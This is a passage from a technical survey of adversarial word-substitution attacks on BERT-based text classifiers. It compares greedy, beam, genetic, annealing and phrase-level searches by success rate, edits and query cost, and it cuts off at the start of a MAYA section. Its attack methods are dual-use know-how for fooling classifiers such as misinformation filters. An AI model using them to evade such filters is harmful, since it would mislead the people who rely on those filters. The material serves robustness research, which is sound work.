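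The interaction between two replacements is the fall they cause together minus the sum of the falls they cause separately. For A and C it is 0.45 − (0.20 + 0.12) = 0.13, so the two reinforce each other. For A and B it is 0.30 − (0.20 + 0.15) = −0.05, so they partly overlap. BERT computes each token's vector from all the others, so replacements can interact in many ways. *BESA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a stronger case from its own experiments, in which changing the three top-ranked words together sometimes failed to mislead a classifier, while changing only the first and third succeeded.

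### Greedy search with fresh scores

The simplest remedy is to measure everything again after each change. At every step, the attacker tries each candidate at each position that is still unchanged, keeps the one replacement that lowers the correct class's probability most, and repeats the procedure on the altered text. After m replacements, this has cost

1 + S · [n + (n − 1) + … + (n − m + 1)]

queries. For three replacements in the ten-word sentence, that is 136 queries, compared with 26 for a fixed ranking. For ten replacements in a 152-word review with five candidates per word, it is 7,376 compared with 203. If the number of necessary changes grows in proportion to the length of the text, the cost of re-scored greedy search grows with the square of the length.

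Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, reduce the number of queries by splitting each step in two. Their attack masks each word of the current text in turn to pick a position, then tries candidates only at that position. One step takes about n + S queries instead of n · S, or 15 instead of 50 for the ten-word sentence. As with TextFooler's ranking, the chosen word may have no effective substitute.

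Even with fresh scores, a greedy search can get stuck because it never undoes a replacement. Ivgi and Berant illustrate this with a short positive text in which the best first replacement lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.60 and the second best lowers it to 0.65. Two versions of the text would flip the prediction, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, but the attacker can only reach them through the second-best replacement. Their solution is best-first search, in which the attacker keeps a list of all the texts scored so far and always continues from the one with the lowest probability. If further changes to one text stop lowering the probability, the search can return to a text it passed over earlier.

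### Beam search

Beam search continues from several texts at once. The attacker scores every one-word change to the original, keeps the best b, then scores every further one-word change to those and again keeps the best b. The number b is the beam width, and with b = 1 the method is the re-scored greedy search. In Ivgi and Berant's example, a width of two would be enough to keep the text at 0.65 in the search. Beam search needs up to b times as many queries as the greedy search.

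*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) combines a beam with a fixed ranking. The attack goes through the words in order of importance, but at each step it selects from the previous step's texts as well as the new ones, so it can leave a word unchanged. With a beam width of two, it solves the invented example. After the first word, the beam holds the original text and the version with A replaced. After the second, it holds the version with only A replaced (0.70) and the version with A and B replaced (0.60). At the third word, the attack finds two texts that flip the prediction, one with all three words replaced and one with only A and C replaced. It returns the one more similar to the original, usually the one with fewer changes.

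Widening the beam helped only slightly in practice. Against BERT on MR, a set of film-review sentences, widening it from one to ten raised the success rate from 89.0% to 92.6% and the number of queries from 101 to 516. The share of words changed fell only from 15.5% to 15.1%. Zhu and colleagues gained more by improving the candidate words. They added BERT's predictions to the word-vector neighbours, apparently without widening the beam, and reached a success rate of 95.3% with 11.7% of the words changed and only 140 queries.

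### Genetic search and particle swarms

A genetic algorithm works on a population of altered texts. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, the population has 60 members, and each starts as the original text with one randomly chosen word replaced by its most damaging candidate. Each generation keeps the most successful text unchanged. To fill each of the other places, the algorithm picks two parents, favoring those that lower the correct class's probability most, and builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other. It then replaces one random word of the child with the best available candidate. The search stops at the first text that flips the prediction, or after 20 generations. Because a child can inherit the change to A from one parent and the change to C from the other, the algorithm can find a pair that works well together without ranking the words.

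Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts, called particles. In each round, it scores every one-word change to each particle and picks one at random. It then mixes the particle with its own best version so far and with the best text found by any particle. This explores more combinations than the genetic algorithm, but it has to try every position in every particle.

The table gives upper limits on the number of queries, calculated from Yoo and colleagues' growth formulas, assuming five candidates per word. The first three methods reach the limit only if they change every word, and the last two only if they run for all 20 rounds.

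| Search method | 10 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 61 | 901 |
| Re-scored greedy search | 276 | 56,626 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 1,851 | 447,751 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Particle swarm | 60,000 | 900,000 |

The limit for the genetic algorithm does not depend on the length of the text, because each member of the population changes one word per generation. All five methods use the class probabilities to decide which unsuccessful text to build on, so an attacker who sees only the predicted class has to search differently.

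Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, found that a narrow beam search can succeed about as often as a particle swarm search. Their beam has a width of three and, on short texts, also carries earlier texts forward. They gave each search method the same substitutes from HowNet and WordNet. Against BERT on IMDB, the beam succeeded on 100% of the reviews and the swarm on 99.8%, and the beam used a quarter of the queries. On SST-2, the beam succeeded on 91.6% and the swarm on 90.9%; on Yelp, the rates were 94.4% and 94.9%. PWWS, which changes words in a fixed order weighted by their best candidates, reached 79.9% on SST-2.

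### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that it can leave a position that no single change would improve. The name comes from the slow cooling of metals. A "temperature" controls how likely the search is to accept a worse change, and it falls as the search goes on.

BESA begins by testing every candidate for every word and recording the one that lowers the correct class's probability most. It then ranks the words by the size of that fall. The annealing stage chooses which of these prepared replacements to combine, and it minimises

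J = P(y | x′) + 0.01 · (number of changed words).

Because of the second term, an extra edit is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. At each temperature T, the attack makes 20 attempts. In each, it replaces a random word from part of the ranking and recomputes J. It keeps the change if J falls, or with probability e^(−d/T) if J rises by d. The attack ends as soon as the prediction flips.

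With the published settings, the temperature has almost no effect on which changes BESA keeps. It takes only three values, 1,000, 500 and about 167, and a single step can raise J by at most 1.01, so even the worst possible step has a more than 99% chance of being kept. In effect, BESA replaces the top-ranked word first and then other highly ranked words in random order. In the published pseudocode, it draws from the words ranked second to fifth at the second temperature and third to ninth at the last, so it can change at most nine words. The random order can still reduce the number of edits. In the invented example, BESA would change A and then have an even chance of trying C before B, in which case it would finish in two edits.

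Yang and colleagues report that BESA flipped BERT's prediction on 97.9% of MR sentences with 11.0% of the words changed. BAE, which also takes its candidates from a masked language model, reached 83.2% with 14.4% changed. On IMDB, BESA reached 99.8% with 2.7% changed, compared with 89.9% and 4.8% for BAE. These differences don't isolate the effect of the search, because the attacks also filter their candidates differently. BESA requires a minimum sentence similarity of only 0.5, whereas BAE's own setting is 0.8. Yang and colleagues measured running time instead of the number of queries. Attacking BERT on 1,000 MR sentences took 6,373 seconds with BESA, 1,945 with BAE and 53,699 with a particle swarm. On the long IMDB reviews, the particle swarm processed only 73 texts in a week.

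### What better search gains when the candidates are the same

Yoo and colleagues also tested these search methods in the benchmark that compared ranking orders. They held the candidates and constraints fixed, allowed each method to change a word at most once, and set no limit on queries. The results below are for BERT. The shares of changed words come only from texts that every method flipped, so a method gets no advantage from failing on the difficult ones.

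| Search method | Yelp, WordNet: success | Queries | Words changed | MR, HowNet: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% | 53.6% | 59 | 7.7% |
| Re-scored greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 78.6% | 214 | 6.1% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 81.2% | 632 | 6.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 80.0% | 1,670 | 6.4% |
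| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% | 82.4% | 2,039 | 6.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from scoring the words again after each change. On Yelp, greedy search with re-scoring changed about 7 words in a 150-word review, compared with 14 for the fixed ranking. A beam of eight used six times as many queries but saved hardly any more edits. The particle swarm had the highest success rate on both datasets, but on Yelp it changed as many words as the fixed ranking, probably because it picks its changes partly at random and has no penalty for extra ones. Excluding one outlier, the swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries as the beam of eight for a success rate 1.2% higher on average. The genetic algorithm was harder to justify because it used more queries than the beam in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

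The 25-point gap between the fixed ranking and the greedy search on MR is unusually large. One likely cause is that the similarity threshold applies to the whole text, so each weak replacement uses up some of the permitted difference. Another possible cause is that the fixed-ranking search stopped early. The experiment's pseudocode ends that search at the first word with no permitted candidate, although the written description has it continue through all the words. If the software followed the pseudocode, part of the gap comes from stopping early rather than from interactions between words.

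With only a few queries available, the fixed rankings succeeded more often than the other methods on Yelp and MR, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. On the short sentence pairs of SNLI, ranking could waste queries. With word-vector candidates, re-scored greedy search needed 7 queries per successful attack and ranking by deletion needed 22, because most words had so few candidates that trying them all took fewer queries than deleting each word first. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and a fixed ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

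A white-box attacker would gain little from ranking words by their gradients. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, deleting or masking words gave a success rate at least as high as gradient ranking.

### When random choices are enough

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, argue that a sophisticated search gains very little on these benchmarks. They added deliberately crude attacks that visit the words in random order and try one replacement at each position. The replacement is a random, the closest or the farthest neighbour in the word-vector space, and the attack keeps it if it lowers the correct class's probability. Another version goes through the text repeatedly and may change the same word again.

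They ran all the methods under two sets of rules. The strict rules are those of Yoo and colleagues for word-vector candidates. These require the old and new words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and the same part of speech. They also require a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares two texts using the vectors that BERT gives their tokens. The loose rules drop these conditions and allow any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours. The table shows the results for BERT on MR.

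| Method | Strict rules: success | Queries | Loose rules: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 100.0% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Re-scored greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 100.0% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Fixed ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Random, repeated passes | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
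| Random, one pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |

Under the strict rules, the attacker has very few replacements to choose from. Berger and colleagues counted the neighbours of each word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and found an average of 0.72, or 2.63 among words that have any. The other two conditions rule out some of these, so trying every option and picking one at random will often produce the same text. They also built an attack that estimates a gradient from the victim's outputs for nearby words, moves the word's vector in that direction and takes the nearest real word. It succeeded on 20.4% of the sentences, about the same as greedy search.

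Without the rules, almost every method that searches changes the classifier's prediction for almost every sentence, and random choice with repeated passes does so in 16 queries. But it changes more than a third of the words, and a single random pass changes half of them. Nothing checks whether the sentence keeps its meaning. Simple heuristics are enough if the attacker only wants a wrong prediction. An attacker who also wants few edits still benefits from a search, since greedy and beam search changed about 9% of the words under the same conditions.

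Both benchmarks found that the available candidates affect the success rate much more than the search method does, and that re-scoring mainly reduces the number of edits. But in Yoo and colleagues' results, the effect of the search method depends on the source of the candidates. With word-vector candidates, the only kind Berger and colleagues tested, the search method also made little difference on MR, where success rates ranged from 17.0% to 21.8%. With HowNet's larger supply of candidates, success rates on the same dataset differed by more than 25 points between search methods.

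### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search has a mathematical guarantee if the effect of each replacement shrinks as the attacker makes others. Let F(A) be the largest fall in the victim's score for the correct class that an attacker can cause by changing only words in the set A. F is submodular if, for any set A inside a larger set B and any word i outside B,

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B).

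Suppose that making another word available to change never helps the attacker more when many words are already available than when fewer are. Then a greedy search that changes k words, re-scoring after each change, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest fall in the classifier's score possible with k words. The guarantee does not cover an attack that ranks the words only once, at the start.

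In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved that the property holds for two simplified kinds of text classifier. One is a convolutional network whose windows do not overlap, so a changed word affects only one window. The other is a recurrent network that carries a single number from each word to the next. Both proofs also restrict the signs of certain weights and the shape of the activation function, which transforms each unit's output.

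BERT satisfies none of these conditions. Self-attention lets a change to one word alter the vectors of all the others, and the weights can have either sign, so one replacement can make another more effective. In the invented example, replacing C lowers the probability by 0.12 in the original text but by 0.25 once A has changed, which breaks the inequality. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the size of the fall in probability and doesn't ensure that the predicted class changes. The best pair in the example lowers the probability by 0.45, and 63% of that fall would leave the correct class at 0.62, so the prediction would stay the same.

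Greedy search may nevertheless come close to the best result on BERT. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers such as BERT may be approximately submodular. In their nine comparisons on BERT, greedy search was on average 2.8 percentage points behind beam search with a width of eight, and never more than 6.4 points behind. This evidence is indirect because beam search can also miss the best combination, and a long text has too many combinations to check them all.

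### Hybrid and Dynamic Select

The sentence-first method that Belde and colleagues published in September 2025 is the sentence-level version of their Hybrid Select algorithm. They introduced Hybrid Select alongside Dynamic Select, and both extend BinarySelect. BinarySelect repeatedly splits the more influential part of a text in two, while the new algorithms split it into N segments and leave the replacement step unchanged. Hybrid Select stops splitting when a segment is no longer than 10% of the original text, then deletes its words one by one. In a 200-word text with N = 3, the segments shrink from about 67 words to 22 and then to 7 or 8, so the attack finds its first word with roughly 17 deletions instead of 200.

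Dynamic Select chooses N based on the text's length. It first sorts a separate set of texts into five length groups and finds the N that needs the fewest queries in each. For IMDB and Yelp, N was 3 for the three shorter groups, 2 for the fourth and 6 for the longest texts. For AG News, it was 2 for all five groups. A combined version passes the chosen N to Hybrid Select.

The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack on DistilBERT, with WordNet synonyms as candidate replacements. Rotten Tomatoes is a dataset of short texts from film reviews. In every case, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for word-by-word ranking.

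| Dataset | Word-by-word ranking | Hybrid, N = 3 | Sentence-level Hybrid, N = 3 | Dynamic | Dynamic and Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 425 | 392 | 362 | 456 | 395 |
| Yelp | 329 | 346 | 319 | 378 | 319 |
| AG News | 153 | 138 | 164 | 169 | 141 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 50 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 37 |

The savings are much smaller than the difference between 17 deletions and 200, because most attacks have to change several words and finding each additional word takes more splitting. Dynamic Select alone never used fewer queries than ordinary ranking. Against DeBERTa, Hybrid Select lowered the average number of queries from 154 to 138 on AG News but raised it from 462 to 497 on Yelp.

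According to the pseudocode, when the attack splits a segment after a replacement, it scores the new segments on the altered text but does not update earlier scores. The method can therefore pick up some interactions between words, but it does not search for them systematically as re-scored greedy search does. Its selection takes less computation but leads to slightly more edits. On IMDB, the sentence-level version changed 9% of the words, compared with 7% for ordinary ranking.

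Attacks that make more queries on the same reviews change much less of the text. PWWS flipped every prediction, making 1,498 queries and changing 5% of the words. CLARE, which can merge and insert words as well as replace them, also flipped every prediction. It changed only 1% of the words but made 29,460 queries.

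## What does replacing two adjacent words at once, or inserting one, add?

TextFooler and BERT-Attack swap one word for another, so the altered text always has as many words as the original. Two slightly later attacks drop this restriction. CLARE (2020) can insert a word or fuse two adjacent words into one, and BU-SPO (2021) can replace a pair of adjacent words with a dictionary synonym. Both did better than the single-word attacks in their own tests. But both also changed the supply of candidates and how the attack orders its edits, so the new operations may not be the reason for the improvement.

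### Three ways to place a mask

CLARE generates every candidate by putting a mask into the text and filling it with a masked language model. Its three actions, as defined in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, differ only in where the mask goes. In the table, ▢ is the mask and i is the position under attack.

| Action | Text with the mask | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
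| Replace | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ▢ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ | none |
| Insert | x₁ … xᵢ ▢ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ | one token longer |
| Merge | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ▢ xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ | one token shorter |

A Merge masks two adjacent tokens and may fill the gap with one of them, in effect deleting the other. For example, it can turn "New York" into "York".

Let x̃ be the text with the mask and x̃_z the same text with the token z in its place. The candidates for an action are the tokens in the language model's vocabulary that pass two thresholds:

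Z = { z : P_MLM(z | x̃) > k and Sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }.

The first threshold, k, rejects tokens that the masked language model finds improbable in the gap, which keeps the text fluent. The second, ℓ, rejects tokens that move the sentence-encoder vector too far, measured in a 15-word window around the edit. Raising either one gives better texts but fewer successful attacks. From the tokens that pass, CLARE picks the one that leaves the correct class with the lowest probability:

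z* = argmin P(y | x̃_z), over all z in Z.

Only this last step needs the victim model, at a cost of one query for each token in Z.

### One sentence through all three actions

The CLARE paper gives the candidates for one news sentence: "Amit Yoran, the government's cybersecurity chief, abruptly resigned yesterday after a year". The table lists the five leading candidates for each action at "cybersecurity". The probabilities in the last column are invented for a victim model that initially assigns 0.90 to "science and technology".

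| Action | Gap | Leading candidates | Most damaging candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's ▢ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence, encryption | intelligence (0.66) |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity ▢ chief | technology, defense, intelligence, program, project | defense (0.81) |
| Merge | the government's ▢ | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist, secretary | secretary (0.52) |

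CLARE keeps only the best action at each position, here the Merge, and discards the other two. This prevents it from editing the same spot repeatedly, for example by merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston". It chooses an action for every other position in the same way, always starting from the original text. It then applies the chosen actions one at a time, starting with the one that lowers the correct class's probability the most. It stops when the predicted class changes or when it reaches a set maximum number of actions.

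In the example, the attack would first change "cybersecurity chief" to "secretary". If the prediction did not change, the attack would also apply the next action on the list, perhaps a replacement for "resigned". TextFooler could not have replaced "cybersecurity", because the word is missing from its table of word vectors.

The example also shows that merging can change which label is correct. "The government's secretary abruptly resigned" no longer mentions technology, so a reader could reasonably file it under world news. Only the similarity threshold can block such an edit, and the published algorithm applies it to each action separately, without checking the finished text with all its edits.

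### How CLARE orders its edits

CLARE scores every action once and never updates the scores, so it can waste edits like any fixed ranking. But unlike BERT-Attack and BAE, it ranks each position by the effect of the token it would put there.

Choosing all the tokens from the original text can also produce neighbouring edits that don't fit together. In a baseball report, for example, CLARE changed the dateline "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". A method that reran the language model after each edit, as BAE does, might have avoided this.

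### Results on fine-tuned BERT

The CLARE paper tested its attack against a fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,000 test texts per dataset, none longer than 100 tokens. The table also includes two datasets from the paper's supplementary experiments: SST-2, whose test set has only about 900 sentences, and DBpedia, a set of short encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes.

| Dataset | TextFooler: success | Tokens changed | BERT-Attack: success | Tokens changed | CLARE: success | Tokens changed |
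|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 56.1% | 23.3% | 63.4% | 7.9% | 79.1% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 77.0% | 16.6% | 71.8% | 10.7% | 79.7% | 10.3% |
| SST-2 | 89.8% | 14.9% | 87.8% | 8.1% | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| DBpedia | 56.2% | 24.9% | 60.7% | 9.1% | 65.8% | 7.0% |

CLARE had the highest success rate and the fewest changes on all four datasets, but its lead varied considerably. On AG News its success rate was almost 16 percentage points higher than BERT-Attack's, while on Yelp it was less than three points higher than TextFooler's, and CLARE changed nearly as many tokens as BERT-Attack. Based on the AG News figures, CLARE would change about three tokens in a 46-word news item, BERT-Attack between three and four, and TextFooler eleven.

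All three attacks used the same kind of similarity check on their candidates, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between TextFooler and BERT-Attack in the BERT-Attack paper. The success rates still depend on the experiment. TextFooler's 56.1% on AG News is far below the 87% in its own paper, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) measured 90.4% for it on a BERT-base even with a cap of 15% on the share of words changed. Part of the gap may be due to punctuation, which CLARE's developers kept in their texts because they had found that removing it made the victim easier to fool. CLARE's 79.1% therefore doesn't show that it is a weaker attack than TextFooler, even though other papers report higher rates for TextFooler.

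CLARE's altered texts were also more fluent than those of BERT-Attack and TextFooler. On AG News, the originals had a perplexity of 62.8 under the language model GPT-2. CLARE's versions averaged 86.0, BERT-Attack's 90.6 and TextFooler's 331.3. When the developers added a GPT-2 filter to TextFooler to remove ill-fitting words, perplexity fell to 144.6, but the success rate also fell, from 56.1% to 23.1%. Synonym tables seem to contain too few words that both fit the context and fool the classifier.

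Human readers agreed with the automatic scores on fluency. For each of 300 news items that both CLARE and TextFooler had flipped, five people compared the two altered versions. Readers found CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56% of responses, and TextFooler's in 16%. For fluency and grammar, the shares were 42% and 9%, with nearly half undecided. But readers gave CLARE's texts the original label 68% of the time, compared with 70% for TextFooler's and 71% for the unaltered texts. The difference between the attacks is within the margin of error, so CLARE's more natural wording did not measurably improve label preservation.

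One of the news items shows how CLARE and TextFooler alter the same text. It reported that Sprint was in talks with Qualcomm about "a network the chipmaker is building to deliver live television". CLARE merged "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm" and replaced "live" with "cable", which changed BERT's classification from science and technology to business. TextFooler caused the same change with "a network the chipmaker is consolidation to doing viva television", plus two more edits earlier in the sentence.

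### What each action contributes

CLARE's developers ran the attack on AG News with one action at a time.

| Version | Success | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 | 0.74 |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 | 0.72 |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.71 |

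The replace-only version of CLARE is almost the same kind of attack as BERT-Attack, and it was only 3.3 points better. That gain comes from ranking positions by their actual candidates, from using a different language model, or from both. Also letting CLARE insert a word or replace two adjacent words at once added 12.4 points. Most of its lead over BERT-Attack on AG News therefore comes from having more than one kind of edit.

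Insertion did slightly better than replacement on its own, which fits Garg and Ramakrishnan's results for BAE. One likely reason is that an inserted word can add evidence for a wrong class without removing anything. In the DBpedia entry on Yellow Rat Bastard, the flagship shop of a clothing chain, CLARE added one word to make the name "Yellow Rat Bastard Mall", and BERT's prediction changed from company to building. CLARE also edited a positive review of a noodle soup to read that the broth "doesn't just taste bland like hot water". The words "bland" and, later in the review, "awfully" were enough to make BERT predict a negative review.

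Merging was clearly the weakest of the three, partly because CLARE merges two words only if they belong to a noun phrase. This restriction gives more grammatical results but rules out merging at many positions. About 31% of its merges joined an adjective and a noun, and 22% joined two nouns. The high similarity of the merge-only texts is probably not a real advantage, since the average covers only the texts that this version flipped, which were mostly the easy ones.

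The developers did not test Replace and Insert together without Merge, so the table doesn't show how much merging adds to an attack that already replaces and inserts. Each extra action also gives the attacker another set of tokens to try at the same position, and the developers did not separate the benefit of having more candidates from the benefit of having different kinds of edit.

Another part of the ablation suggests how much the supply of candidate tokens matters. When the developers replaced the language-model threshold with 200 random tokens per gap, success rose to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled to 162.8 and similarity fell to 0.61. Dropping the similarity threshold instead raised success only to 82.4%. Requiring tokens to fit their context limits the attack's success much more than the similarity check does.

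CLARE's success rate was about the same with a small, distilled RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) as with BERT-base, at 79.1% and 78.4%. But with BERT-base, CLARE had to change 8.3% of the tokens instead of 6.1%. Its developers suspect, as Garg and Ramakrishnan did for BAE, that BERT's predictions are less effective against a victim model built on BERT.

### The price in queries

CLARE tries every acceptable token for three actions at every position before it makes its first edit. If Rᵢ, Iᵢ and Mᵢ are the numbers of candidates for the three actions at position i, and the attack then applies m actions, the total is

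Q ≈ 1 + Σᵢ (Rᵢ + Iᵢ + Mᵢ) + m.

A fixed ranking by deletion pays for candidates only at the words it actually tries to change. CLARE pays for them everywhere.

The CLARE paper reports a speed of about seven seconds per news item on one graphics card, but no query counts. Belde and colleagues reported query counts in 2025, when they compared CLARE with the single-word attack PWWS in attacks on DistilBERT.

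| Dataset | PWWS: success | Queries | Words changed | CLARE: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86% | 139 | 12% | 100% | 1,605 | 7% |
| AG News | 62% | 338 | 20% | 97% | 8,113 | 8% |
| Yelp | 99% | 934 | 6% | 100% | 20,194 | 3% |

These results confirm that CLARE needs few edits, and on AG News it also succeeded far more often. But it used between 11 and 24 times as many queries as PWWS. If the software followed the published algorithm and scored each candidate once, 8,113 queries for a 43-word news item means it tried nearly 190 candidates per word. For comparison, in the 2022 information-bottleneck experiments, TextFooler used 314 queries and BERT-Attack used 414 against BERT-base on AG News.

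A limit on queries can cancel the advantage of these edits. Belde and colleagues attacked DeBERTa on IMDB reviews and had to cap CLARE at 25,000 queries because of their hardware. Under that cap, CLARE flipped 51% of the predictions. Their sentence-first method flipped 71% with an average of 302 queries, but it changed about 8% of the words, compared with only 1% for CLARE.

Each query can also take longer. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) adapted CLARE and BAE's replacement mode to several languages and found that CLARE took about ten times as long per query. Attackers who can accept the slowdown still use CLARE. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) added it as the last stage in a collection of older attacks for a competition on fooling misinformation classifiers. This raised both the success rate and the competition's combined score.

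### Pairs from a dictionary

CLARE's Merge action turns two words into one, but no single CLARE action turns "New York" into "Empire State". Two separate replacements would have to pass through a combination such as "Empire York", to which a language model would assign low probability. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents BU-SPO, which finds such phrases by looking them up. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested BU-SPO only on convolutional and recurrent networks, but they tested BESA, their simulated-annealing attack, on BERT.

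BU-SPO first prepares one substitute for each position, as follows:

1. Join the word to the next one and look the pair up in WordNet.
2. If the pair has synonyms there, use them as the candidates and skip both single words.
3. If it has none, collect single-word candidates from WordNet and HowNet that are the same part of speech.
4. If the word is a name, add the most frequent name of the same type from texts of the other classes.
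5. Submit the text with each candidate in turn and keep the one that lowers the correct class's probability most.

A two-word phrase can have a synonym with a different number of words. WordNet gives "secondary school" for "high school", but also "IT" for "information technology" and "ballplayer" for "baseball player". However, a dictionary lookup does not identify which sense of a phrase a text uses. BU-SPO replaced "New York" with "Empire State", a name for the state, in the dateline of a news item sent from the city.

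The attack then combines the prepared substitutes by greedy search, rescoring them in every round, until the prediction changes or it has made 20 replacements. Each position has only one substitute, so each round needs few queries. For a text with 38 positions, four rounds take at most 38 + 37 + 36 + 35 = 146 queries, in addition to those used to prepare the substitutes. Trying five candidates at every position in every round would take 730.

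BU-SPO returns the first text it finds that flips the classifier's prediction. A second version, BU-SPOF, finishes the round, collects every combination that flips the prediction and returns the one most similar to the original. For the "New York" dateline, two edits each flipped the prediction, and BU-SPOF returned "Empire State" because its similarity score was 0.988, compared with 0.972 for the other.

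The two papers on the method do not report query counts. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (2021), which calls the method BU-MHS, gives running times for AG News. The attack took 2.9 hours against a convolutional network and 8.5 hours against a recurrent one. PWWS took 1.1 and 2.6 hours, and TextFooler took about ten minutes against each.

### What caused BU-SPO's gain

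Yang and colleagues built the attack in steps, so we can see what each part contributed. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, which average 227 words.

| Version | What is new | Success | Average replacements | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, at most 20 replacements | Fixed order, WordNet synonyms | 90.6% | 5.87 | 0.991 |
| U-SPO | Fresh scores after each change | 95.6% | 4.50 | 0.992 |
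| HU-SPO | More candidates, from HowNet | 100% | 2.07 | 0.995 |
| BU-SPO | Word pairs | 100% | 2.11 | 0.995 |
| BU-SPOF | Choice of the most similar text | 100% | 2.06 | 0.997 |

The adaptive search reduced the number of replacements per review by 1.37, and the additional candidates reduced it by another 2.43. Adding pairs did not reduce it further. BU-SPO's low count comes mostly from having more single-word candidates and partly from better search, so it is not evidence that replacing adjacent words together reduces the number of edits.

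The results are similar for the other victim models and datasets. Yang and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and dataset, including some with questions from Yahoo! Answers. With pairs, the average number of replacements rose in eight of the nine and fell only for one recurrent network on IMDB, from 2.67 to 2.58. The success rate fell in seven and stayed at 100% in the other two. The largest fall was on the Yahoo questions, from 88.0% to 85.6%.

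The rule that gives pairs precedence is the likely cause. When a pair has even one synonym in WordNet, BU-SPO drops all the single-word candidates for both words, which may include a more damaging one. The experiment therefore measured pairs as a replacement for single words at certain positions. Pairs might have done better if the attack had kept the single-word candidates as well.

The average count is uncertain for two reasons. First, the papers do not make clear whether a replaced pair adds one or two to the average. If it adds two, the number of operations could have fallen slightly while the number of words rose. Second, the runs seem to have differed in more than the part under test. BU-SPOF's filter only chooses among combinations with the same number of operations, yet on IMDB with a bidirectional recurrent network the average dropped from 2.33 to 1.62. The difference between 2.07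 and 2.11 is negligible compared with that drop. The lower success rates do not depend on how one counts a pair.

Yang and colleagues argue that the real purpose of replacing pairs is to keep the text natural. Their examples support this. To fool a classifier of Yahoo questions, the single-word version changed "baseball player" to "baseball cubicle" in "How do I become a baseball player?", while the version with pairs used "ballplayer". Pairs raised the similarity score in seven of the nine combinations, but never by more than 0.005, whereas the filter raised it by up to 0.047 without pairs. Scores from a sentence encoder may not reflect how odd "baseball cubicle" sounds, and the papers include no human ratings that could.

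Neither paper tested attacks on BERT, so the effect of dictionary pairs on it remains unknown from this work. The finding about candidates probably carries over, since Yoo and colleagues saw the same effect on BERT, but the finding about pairs may not. CLARE's merge-only version flipped 47.2% of BERT's predictions on AG News, but it chose its tokens with a language model and always shortened the text. In 2022, Lei and colleagues came closer to testing longer edits when they compared CLARE with an attack that generates whole replacement phrases.

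## What does rewriting whole phrases add?

MAYA (2021) and PLAT (2022) use language models to write new phrases, so they aren't limited to those listed in a dictionary and can replace several consecutive words with almost any others. In their developers' tests, both flipped BERT's predictions more often than single-word attacks did. But the advantage ranged from about 1 percentage point to 30, and much of it seems to come from looser constraints and more candidate replacements.

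### How a parser finds phrases

A text of n words contains n(n − 1)/2 runs of two or more adjacent words. Most are useless as targets, like "film bored most" in "The new film bored most of the audience". Both attacks therefore start with a constituency parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases. It splits this sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, then splits those until only single words remain.

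| Phrase | Type |
|---|---|
| The new film bored most of the audience | sentence |
| The new film | noun phrase |
| bored most of the audience | verb phrase |
| most of the audience | noun phrase |
| of the audience | prepositional phrase |
| the audience | noun phrase |

The parser leaves 6 of the 28 possible runs of words as targets. If every phrase splits into at least two parts, a sentence of n words has at most n − 1 phrases of two or more words, so the number of targets grows at most in proportion to the sentence's length rather than to the square of its length.

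### MAYA paraphrases each phrase separately

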